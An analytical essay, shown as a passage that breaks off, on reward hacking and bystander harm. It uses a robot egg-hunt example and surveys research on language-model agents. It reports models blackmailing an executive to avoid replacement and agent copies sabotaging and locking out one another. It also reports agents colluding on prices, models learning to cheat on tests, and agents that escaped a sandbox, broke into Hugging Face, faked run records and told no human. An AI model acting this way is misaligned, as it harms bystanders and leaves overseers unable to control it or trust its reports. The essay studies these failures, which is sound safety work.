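Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy is wrong only about policies that no robot would ever find, so a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They give the example of a dishwashing reward, which would undervalue an agent that happened to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

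*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward when the agent follows some reference policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. If honest play is the reference and there is no deadline, the robot that maximises eggs earns a true reward of $20 - 40 = -20$, against 6 for honest play, so the egg count is hackable. In the six-minute hunt, honest play collects the most eggs, so the egg count isn't hackable. This definition is closer to what most designers worry about, but it covers only the best policy for the proxy, and a learner that stops partway may have settled on a different one.

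### Rewarding the means as well as the end

Designers sometimes put too much into a reward. To speed up learning, they may reward the agent for steps toward the goal, which researchers call reward shaping. Krakovna and colleagues explain the CoastRunners boat's behavior this way. The targets along the route were supposed to lead the agent around the course, but it learned to collect them without going around.

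*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that treating means even slightly as ends can ruin a policy. Its example has three situations. The agent spends most of its time in the first, where the reward is 0. The second is an intermediate step with a reward of $-1$, and the third is the goal, which comes just after it and gives a large reward $M$. The agent can wait at the intermediate step indefinitely. After reaching the goal, it returns to the first situation, where each turn it has only a small chance $\epsilon$ of getting back to the intermediate step.

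Let $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$. A full cycle then takes 102 turns on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a turn. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for the intermediate step, a twentieth of the value of the goal. Under this faulty reward, an agent earns 105 every 102 turns, or about 1.03 a turn, if it keeps going for the goal, and 5 every turn if it stops at the intermediate step. The agent therefore stops there, and its true reward is $-1$ a turn, the worst possible.

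Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens no matter how small a fixed share of the reward comes from mixing in the value of the means, provided that $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. Their theorem covers only this three-situation example. For other environments, they suggest two warning signs: the agent can't return often to the most rewarding situations, and it can return easily to promising ones that give little reward in themselves.

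A reward learned from people's choices can have the same fault. When people compare two short clips of an agent at work, they tend to prefer the one that seems more likely to lead to a good result. A standard learning method assumes they are judging only what happens within the clip. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top of the ladder.

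Suppose the designer of the egg hunt notices that the robot does best when the garden path is clear, and adds a point for every minute the path has no child on it. Suppose also that at least one child is always on the path while any are still hunting. Before this change, the robot had no reason to touch anyone in the sixty-egg garden with a ten-minute limit. With the bonus, honest play still scores 10, but removing all four children scores 12, because it takes four minutes and leaves six in which the robot earns one point a minute for an egg and another for the clear path.

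The problem gets worse if the robot stays on after the hunt. It keeps receiving the bonus after the eggs run out, so even a tiny bonus eventually outweighs all the eggs. The robot then has a reason to keep the children in the shed when there is nothing left to collect. A designer who wants shaping rewards can avoid this by rewarding progress and subtracting the same amount when progress is lost, so that a robot that ends up where it began gains nothing.

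### When the reward is right

If the harmful runs instead score badly, the fault may be *goal misgeneralisation*, which means pursuing a wrong goal in new situations although the reward in training was right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply the term only when the agent is still capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which excludes agents that merely break down.

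One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which it didn't know in advance. During training, it learned to follow a partner that always took the right route. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that took a wrong route, and the agent followed it too, steering skilfully around obstacles and collecting one negative reward after another, although it could observe those rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. That was a failure of capability, and it did less damage, since an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1.

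Another agent collected apples for one point each and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. Shah and colleagues trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it kept gathering shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen gardens without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

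In an egg-hunt version, the robot has the same reward as before, one point per egg and minus ten for each child hurt. The designer trains it only in gardens where no child stands in its way. There, "collect eggs without hurting anyone" and "take the straightest line to the next egg" produce the same behaviour and score, so training does not distinguish them. On the day of the hunt, a toddler sits on the path. Going around would leave the robot with 5.2 eggs. Instead, it goes straight through, hurts the toddler and finishes with six eggs, for a score of $6 - 10 = -4$.

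Rescoring this run shows that the reward function gave it a low score, so the designer doesn't need to change the reward. Before blaming the robot's goal, the designer can test the robot with a wheelbarrow in its path. If it hits the wheelbarrow too, it may be unable to steer around things, or it may need a better camera. If it avoids the wheelbarrow but hit the toddler, it more likely learned to avoid only the things that stood in its way in training, which never included children. The remedy is more varied practice, preferably with dolls in place of children.

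Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment as part of the specification, so they could also call the absence of toddlers from the training gardens a specification error. The disagreement is about labels, since the designer has to change the gardens and not the formula in either case.

### Why many goals favour an empty garden

A more general argument holds that the problem extends beyond this robot and its reward, because agents with a wide range of goals do better when they have more resources and nobody can interfere with them. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. Russell's coffee robot and its off switch illustrate the version about survival, which Marklund and colleagues trace to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

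Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this idea mathematically in 2021. They proved, in Skalse and colleagues' summary, that the best policies tend to seek power in most environments of the standard kind and for most reward functions. Power here means having more options left. For example, a robot might have to choose between a left door that leads to one room and a right door that leads to three, with no way back. If the reward is equally likely to favour any of the four rooms, the right door is the better choice three times out of four.

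A robot alone in the garden can collect more eggs, sort them by colour or hide them all again. Each of those goals gives it some reason to want the children gone, unlike the goal of making them laugh.

The argument has several gaps between its premises and the conclusion that the robot would shut a child in a shed. "Most reward functions" is a count over possible goals, and designers don't choose goals at random. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes that behaviour the best one. The theorem is also about the best policies, which trained agents often don't reach. Finally, gaining power means giving something up. In the six-minute hunt, the robot gives up four eggs to empty the garden.

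Bostrom and others went further and argued that power-seeking could make even a slightly wrong reward catastrophic. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues noted that nobody had rigorously established this. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, have since proved a version of it under stated conditions. Their agent knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, with no regard to how the agent brings them about. To keep such an agent safe, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's real preferences:

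$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. $V$ is the lowest true reward the designer would accept, and $q$ is roughly what the designer would get from an agent maximising an arbitrary objective. The second factor measures, in bits, how far apart $V$ and $q$ are.

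How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With $V = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the second factor is about 2.3 and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for a coding agent because they suppose that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case most were unattainable.

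They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, so a robot told that locking children in the shed is bad would learn nothing about locking them in the greenhouse. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the value of one group still reveals nothing about the value of another. People generalise far better than that, and it is an open question whether a learned reward does too.

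Their point about repairs doesn't depend on the theorem. They imagine an agent that runs an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. To reduce outages, it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can rule out either trick after seeing it, but there are too many unseen tricks to list. Likewise, the egg robot's designer could put a lock on the shed and then find the robot making toddlers scream.

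According to the same work, however, most known cases of reward hacking are harmless. Under its conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe because an agent needs a lot of skill to cause a catastrophe. Limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can even make an imperfect objective useful. For example, the planner that looked only six minutes ahead in the thirty-egg garden hunted eggs perfectly well.

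### Whether trained agents turn out callous

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who called such agents "ruthless sociopaths", makes a broader claim than any of these theorems. He argues that powerful agents built by reinforcement learning or search will tend to be callous under any reward their designers are likely to write. The reward has to be written as code, and nobody knows how to write one for the real world that would have good results if an agent pursued it ruthlessly. He has looked at many proposed rewards and expects all of them to fail.

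Replacing the code with a trained model that judges the agent's behaviour doesn't satisfy him either. When researchers search for the input that maximises an image classifier's output, they get bizarre pictures that resemble nothing in its training data. He expects an agent working hard to maximise a trained judge's score to behave just as strangely.

One objection is that trained agents don't literally maximise their reward. Training may produce a set of habits with no representation of the reward. The robot in the fifteen-egg garden might never discover that removing all four children would increase its reward.

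Byrnes accepts the premise but replies that an agent can be callous, by which he means lacking concern for people, without maximising anything. An agent that wants nothing in particular won't be able to carry out long and difficult projects, and he expects researchers to keep working until they have one that can. Wanting many things at once helps only if concern for people is one of them. An agent that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no kinder than one that wanted only paperclips.

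A more hopeful version of the objection is that an agent might behave kindly by chance early on, be rewarded for it and become kinder. Byrnes thinks it would more probably learn to want whatever is most closely tied to the reward. If an agent is rewarded when its supervisor smiles, "make the supervisor smile" is easier to learn than "be kind", and the smile comes closer in time to the reward and predicts it better than kindness does.

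His reply is more convincing about the robot's motives than about its conduct. A robot with no concern for children will still leave them alone if harming them gains it nothing, or if it never discovers that harming them would help. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres supports the objectors on one point, because it kept to a habit from training while its reward went down. A robot used to walking around children might likewise keep doing so in a garden where knocking them over would save time. But the habit of following its partner is what lowered the agent's reward, so a designer who relies on habits needs to know which ones the robot has learned.

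Byrnes sees humans as an exception. He believes their brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, yet most people are not callous. He attributes this to an unusual built-in reward that nobody yet understands well enough to copy, so he calls the approach terrifying but not certain to end in disaster. He also mostly excludes today's language models from his argument, because they choose their words mainly by imitating human writing, but he suspects that the reinforcement learning added afterwards pushes them toward callousness.

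## The same pattern in language-model agents

Unlike the robot in the garden, which learned only from eggs and points, a language-model agent starts from human writing. Its developer trains a model to predict text, trains it further to follow instructions, and then connects it to tools so that it can send emails, edit files or run programs. Such a model can explain why nobody should shut a child in a shed, but an agent built on it might still shut one in if that helped it complete the task.

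Researchers have looked for this pattern in staged tests, where they invent the situation and nobody can get hurt, and in training experiments, where they change what they reward a model for and see how its behaviour changes. In July 2026, agents also did real damage to a company that had no part in their task. We can ask the same questions about each case as about the garden: whether harming others helped with the task, whether the agent recognised the harm, and whether anyone had told it not to cause harm.

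Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it. If a model writes that a plan is unethical, it can evidently recognise the harm. But a model may not write down everything that affects its choice, so researchers can't rule out a harmful motive just because the reasoning looks harmless.

### Blackmail in a staged office

In June 2025, Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers by giving them access to the email of an invented company. In one scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industry. It could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another system. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

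The model can't push past the executive as the robot pushes past the toddler. It has to frighten him into changing his mind, which is closer to making the toddler scream. Blackmail was an effective option because the researchers had removed most of the others. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the message anyway.

When the researchers added instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, a blackmail rate of 96% fell to 37%. Such an instruction would have no effect on the egg-counting robot unless someone also changed its reward.

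Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it called the situation real and in 6.5% of those where it called it a test. This is evidence against the view that the model was only playing along with a story. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and a model that was going to refuse anyway may have been more likely to remark that the scene looked staged. Anthropic said it knew of no such blackmail by a model in ordinary use, and that its scenario left the model unusually few options.

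### Rivals and customers

The blackmail test involved one agent and one victim. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test, based on something researchers had seen in real use, in which agents got in each other's way. The researchers started three copies of the same model and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, no copy knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs per model.

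The copies soon took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly stopped the others' work, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. They were in a similar position to the robot rewarded only for an outright win. Each copy has to shut out both rivals, because either one could otherwise replace the program with its own version.

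Some of the copies recognised the harm. One, running on the model Mythos Preview, considered revoking the others' access and wrote that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable. Another, running on Opus 4.8, later admitted it had behaved badly by hiding a program from the others. The copies had conflicting tasks, and Anthropic's description of the set-up mentions no rule against sabotage.

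In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one copy locked the others out or the run did not end within the four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of these, the copies apologised in written notes, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. A truce would not help the robot in the garden, since it scores more by removing the children.

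The more capable models weren't simply gentler, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. Making peace later doesn't undo the harm, just as an apology from the robot wouldn't undo shutting a child in the shed for ten minutes.

A truce could also mean that some users didn't get what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to see which version performed best. One copy proposed measures that looked neutral but would probably favour its own language, and noted in its reasoning that it should not be seen choosing them for that purpose. The losing copies accepted the result and abandoned their users' tasks.

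That conflict involved only copies of a model. In another of Anthropic's tests, the harm would have fallen on customers, who are true bystanders. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

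The bidders that Farquhar and colleagues trained from scratch also found collusion by chance, but they kept returning to competition. The language-model agents discovered it without any training rounds. Human writing includes a lot about price wars and cartels, and a model can use it to plan a cartel as well as to explain what is wrong with one.

Agents can also do damage without attacking anyone. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a place thirty times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The flood of requests did not benefit even the agents that caused it. They had all responded to the shortage in the same way, as copies of one model are likely to do.

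### Training models to compete or cheat

These tests show what finished models do, but not whether rewarding a model for success makes it behave worse. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford studied this in 2025 using models that wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The models competed for an audience simulated by another language model, and El and Zou trained them on that audience's preferences.

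Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

Like the egg count, this reward left out something important, in this case the truth. The gains were small, but the robot also gains only half an egg by removing the first child. The percentages are relative increases, so a large percentage can reflect a small starting number. A simulated audience may also believe claims that people would recognize as false, or the reverse.

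In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on a different danger, that a model rewarded for one kind of cheating may pick up other kinds of misconduct. The researchers took a model trained only to predict text and trained it further on a mixture of 99% ordinary documents and 1% invented ones describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a failed test look like a success. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing ones where those cheats worked.

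The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with people who had harmful purposes. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. The released models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 did none of this on the same tests. Ordinary chat-style safety training made the cheating model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

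One of the remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated almost every time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model had learned from human text that people who cheat tend to do other bad things too. On this explanation, cheating is no longer a sign of bad character when the instructions permit it, so the model is less likely to misbehave in other ways.

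In the garden, this would be like telling the robot during practice that pushing is part of today's game. It wouldn't help the egg-counting robot, which has no idea of itself as good or bad that could lead it from pushing to lying, and the robot would keep pushing. The remedy limits what else a language model learns from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward, so the designer still has to fix the egg count.

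The result gives some support to Byrnes's suspicion that reinforcement learning pushes language models toward callousness. But the model behaved very differently afterward depending on which instructions it had been given, even though the reward was the same. So what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how it interprets the rewarded act. The model was also taught the cheats in advance, which gave it a head start.

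Anthropic later made a more extreme version on purpose. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that the company trained a large model on many of its own tasks that were open to cheating. The researchers thought a normal training run could plausibly produce a similar model if they did not work hard to prevent and detect cheating. In simulated tests, the model escaped its closed environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it helped with requests for weapons meant to kill civilians.

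The other organisations in that test were simulated. Tangermann notes that by the time Anthropic described the model, OpenAI agents had broken into a real company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other and from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to people who weren't involved in the test.

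For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

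The trouble began with tasks that had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check the record of each run and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they did not just submit the flags. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks on the first day. Instead, they spent several days trying to get past the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

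In the egg-hunt version, a robot would find a full basket in the kitchen. Believing the parents will reject eggs that didn't come from the garden, it would break into a neighbour's house to look for the rules. The neighbour is neither a rival nor an obstacle, and the robot gains nothing from the break-in, because the parents were going to count whatever was in its basket.

In the numerical model, harm increases the robot's reward and the robot correctly estimates by how much, but at OpenAI, harm seemed promising to the agents because they were wrong about their own reward. Calculating the true rewards in advance, as we did for the garden, would not have predicted the attack.

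### What the agents were looking for

METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked. Much of the press said that they wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July, a month before METR's conclusion, that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI says that agents inferred Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks.

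METR based this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. AI agents tagged every motive they found in that reasoning, so one of the 100 could have several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
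| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the tagging agents had to pick one main motive, they chose the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or records in about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want a record of an earlier attempt so that it could copy the answer, or so that it could learn how the scorer had treated that attempt. The press account therefore describes a motive that most of the agents had, but probably not their main one. Many already believed that their task had no solution to steal.

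The distinction makes little difference to Hugging Face, but it matters a great deal to a designer. If the agents were after answers, locking up the answers would remove the motive. If they were after the scorer, the designer would need to let an agent with an impossible task say so and stop without being marked down.

### What they knew and what they had been told

Fortune also reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's technical account said that the agent wasn't trying to break things and had been somewhat cautious. The agents' reasoning, which METR read later, is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI didn't know. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then justified continuing by saying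 that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

A few agents showed some restraint. One called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, although it kept using access it had no right to. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. A fellow agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Their scruples were real but narrow, since by then they were using a computer they had broken into.

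The instructions had told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This ruled out the cheating, but as a condition for passing rather than a protection for other people, and the agents treated it that way. They looked for ways to make a forbidden method look like the permitted one, which led them to Hugging Face. The warning gave them a reason to go there that an agent expecting no check would not have had.

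METR also found clear signs that 96 agents, about 7% of those it studied, had faked part of the record of what they did. All the cases it found were small trials. In their reasoning, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer and hardly ever people.

None of the agents told a human. Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only between three and six agents that considered it. One wrote that reporting exposed login details wasn't its task, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and didn't look for one.

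### Loyal to each other

The egg-hunting robot tries only to fill its own basket, but many of the agents at OpenAI gave up their own chance of success to help the others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, so that the rest could learn from the results. One agent worried about wasting its large remaining budget, but agreed after others on the board urged it to sacrifice itself. METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

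So "ruthless sociopath" is a poor fit for these agents. Their reasoning showed concern for their peers and a little for outsiders, but their concern for outsiders rarely changed what they did. This matters to designers who want an agent to care about others, because caring about only some of them can make things worse for the rest. For example, four robots that help each other could remove children from the garden faster than one robot could.

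OpenAI says it trained the internal model for collaboration as well as persistence. One of its researchers suggested to METR that this training could explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board usually had impossible tasks. The 533 had also been cheating together for hours before the attack, so we can't infer from their rate how often an ordinary agent would attack a bystander.

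### Two months of warnings

A reader of Armstrong's gridworld post objected that somebody would surely notice before the robot had all its blocks in the hole. People at OpenAI did notice what their agents were doing. By late May, one team had seen an agent using an earlier message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using a shared system as a message board, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity brought that system down on July 4. OpenAI repaired it, paused its cyber tests and restarted them on July 7, and agents built a new message board the next day.

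The earliest case in OpenAI's account involved a spreadsheet task, not hacking. On May 8, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time and tried to get onto the internet. On May 12, another agent in the same position left a note asking whether anyone had the file it needed, and the next day other agents began finding such notes.

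This resembles the robot that discovers its first removal by chance and can then build on it. OpenAI says the internal model's training overlapped with the period when the notes and the internet access were available. The first thing to check would be whether training rewarded their use, which the overlap alone doesn't establish.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had such incidents. It disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, as Tangermann mentions. Anthropic has since said that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws a parallel between the OpenAI agents' failure to report the swarm and an incident involving Mythos at the UK's AI Security Institute.

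### Other explanations

Language models learn from fiction as well as fact, so an agent might behave badly because its situation resembles a story in which a machine behaves badly. This explanation is most plausible for the blackmail test, which included an affair, an afternoon deadline and conveniently placed emails. The messages at OpenAI were also sometimes dramatic, as when one agent asked another whether it would accept "permadeath". But role-play would only explain why an agent acts this way. It wouldn't reduce the harm to other people, such as a child whom the robot shuts in the shed because it has read about wicked robots.

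The charge that researchers contrived the situation also applies best to the blackmail test, since Anthropic deliberately left the model few other options. It applies less well to OpenAI's agents, because nobody designed the impossible tasks as a temptation, and a spreadsheet task with missing files is ordinary office work. But asking an agent to break into software for days does steer it toward that kind of behavior. METR thinks the nature of the test contributed, because an impossible task drives agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and these tasks gave them reasons to look for material outside.

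OpenAI had also run the models without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products, because it wanted to measure their full capabilities. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Their absence would explain why the attack got so far, but not why the agents chose it. Similarly, a parent's absence explains how the robot got four children into the shed, but not why it did so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says both that the models had reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The internal model wasn't meant for release, but as far as METR could tell, nobody had built it to misbehave.

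The agents might instead have been confused about what was real, but the OpenAI agents' own words are evidence against this. One called what it had found a "massive real HF security breach", and the agent that vetoed the email did so because a real person would receive it. The agents were certainly confused about much else. They believed in a scorer that wasn't there, and some thought that Hugging Face might be hosting their target programs. In Anthropic's test with three copies, each copy mistook the others' work for sabotage before any sabotage had begun.

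All of this depends on quickly reading transcripts that were often millions of words long. METR's investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had put a harmless-sounding label on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis, meant to check the first, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved.

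## Deciding which harms to rule out

If any loss counts as harm, the obvious instruction, "do not harm anyone", would keep the robot out of the hunt entirely. Four children sharing thirty eggs get 7.5 each, but they get only 6 each if the robot joins, even if it plays fair. The same reading of the instruction would also stop a fifth child from joining.

### Fair and unfair losses

John Stuart Mill dealt with this difficulty in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may interfere only to prevent harm to others, but he didn't think every such harm justifies interference. Whoever wins a competitive examination gains from the wasted effort and disappointment of the losers. Mill argued that the losers have no right to protection from that kind of loss, and that society should step in only when the winner has used "fraud or treachery, and force".

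Under this test, the robot may race a child to an egg but may not shove the child or lock the shed door. Making a toddler scream so that the parents clear the garden is closest to treachery, since the parents act on a false alarm. Quietly taking an egg from a child's basket involves no force and perhaps no deceit, so a designer who uses Mill's list should add theft to it.

Mill tolerates competition because it serves the general interest, but a particular contest may not. A robot that picks up ten eggs a minute would take about 21 of the thirty by fair means. That would leave the children about 8.6 between them, fewer than the ten they keep when the slower robot puts all four children out of the hunt. The parents would have good reason to keep the faster robot out, but they would need a rule about who may enter, or a speed limit, rather than a wider definition of harm.

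### Two definitions of harm

Mill doesn't explain how to tell whether an action has harmed someone, or by how much. The most widely accepted answer in philosophy is the *counterfactual comparative account*. Under this account, an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not done it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They compare the action $a$ with a *default action* $\bar a$, which need not be doing nothing. If chance plays no part, the harm is

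$$h = \max\{0,\; U(\bar a) - U(a)\}.$$

$U$ is the affected person's utility, a number for how well things go for them, and is unrelated to the robot's reward. If chance plays a part, the calculation averages over what the default action might have led to, given what actually happened.

Let a child's utility be the number of eggs collected, minus ten for an injury. If the robot shoves a child out of the hunt in the first minute, the child ends up with one egg and an injury, for a utility of $-9$. In a fair hunt the child's utility would have been 6, so the shove does 15 units of harm.

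Their main example shows why the cause of an injury matters. Half of all patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the first kills nobody, while half of the people killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

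A reward that subtracts points for every injured child, whatever the cause, would ignore this distinction. The robot would lose points when a child slipped on wet grass, so it could improve its score by keeping the children indoors. Richens and colleagues describe an imaginary investment assistant with a similar fault. It is penalized for variable returns, so it would reduce or cancel its client's investment rather than make a trade certain to add $10.

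Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* $d$ instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it leaves them with a utility below $d$, and if taking it rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers set the amount of harm at

$$\min(d, u') - u,$$

where $u$ is the person's actual utility and $u'$ is their utility in the better outcome. If several alternatives would have been better, the largest result counts. With $d = 6$, the shove again does 15 units of harm. Fair play does none, because it leaves each child with exactly 6, even though the children would have had 7.5 if the robot had stayed away.

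The definitions give different answers about accidents. Suppose the robot is playing fair and runs over a toddler's foot. If fair play is the default action, the robot did what the default required, so the formula from Richens and colleagues gives zero harm. If the default is instead a utility of 6, the injured toddler is well below it, so the robot has done harm. Beckers and colleagues make this objection to the formula using a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction.

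Richens and colleagues would answer that anyone asking about the drug should compare it with no treatment. That works for a person judging one past case, but the robot needs a rule before the hunt starts, and a default utility is easier to set in advance.

### Choosing the baseline

Both definitions depend on a *baseline*, the alternative course of events we compare the outcome with. This table gives the harm to one child under three baselines.

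| What the robot does | Child's utility | Baseline: robot absent | Baseline: robot idle | Baseline: robot plays fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects eggs fairly | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shoves this child out in the first minute | −9 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 15 |
| Shoves a different child out in the first minute | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shove is harmful under every baseline, so ruling it out doesn't require choosing one. Whether fair play counts as harmful depends on the baseline, and only the fair-play baseline lets the robot take part.

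Using an absent robot or an idle one as the baseline gives the same numbers here, but the results can differ when someone relies on the robot. Suppose the robot is holding a ladder for a child climbing to reach an egg, and it lets go to chase another egg. If the baseline is an absent robot, letting go counts as harm because the child would not have climbed the ladder without the robot there. If the baseline is an idle robot, and "idle" means its motors have stopped, letting go doesn't count as harm because the child would have fallen anyway. Beckers and colleagues raise a related objection to using "no treatment" as the medical default, since a hospital that treated nobody would then count as harming no one.

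The right baseline depends on what people are entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. In the egg hunt, if the parents agreed to let the robot compete, a child can reasonably expect six eggs. If they agreed only to let it carry baskets, the child can expect 7.5, and the robot does harm by collecting eggs for itself.

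The last row of the table shows why harm shouldn't be judged by the children's combined total. When the robot removes one child, the four children still end up with 23.5 eggs between them, compared with 24 in a fair hunt, so a designer who counted only the total would see a loss of half an egg.

### A child who would have fallen anyway

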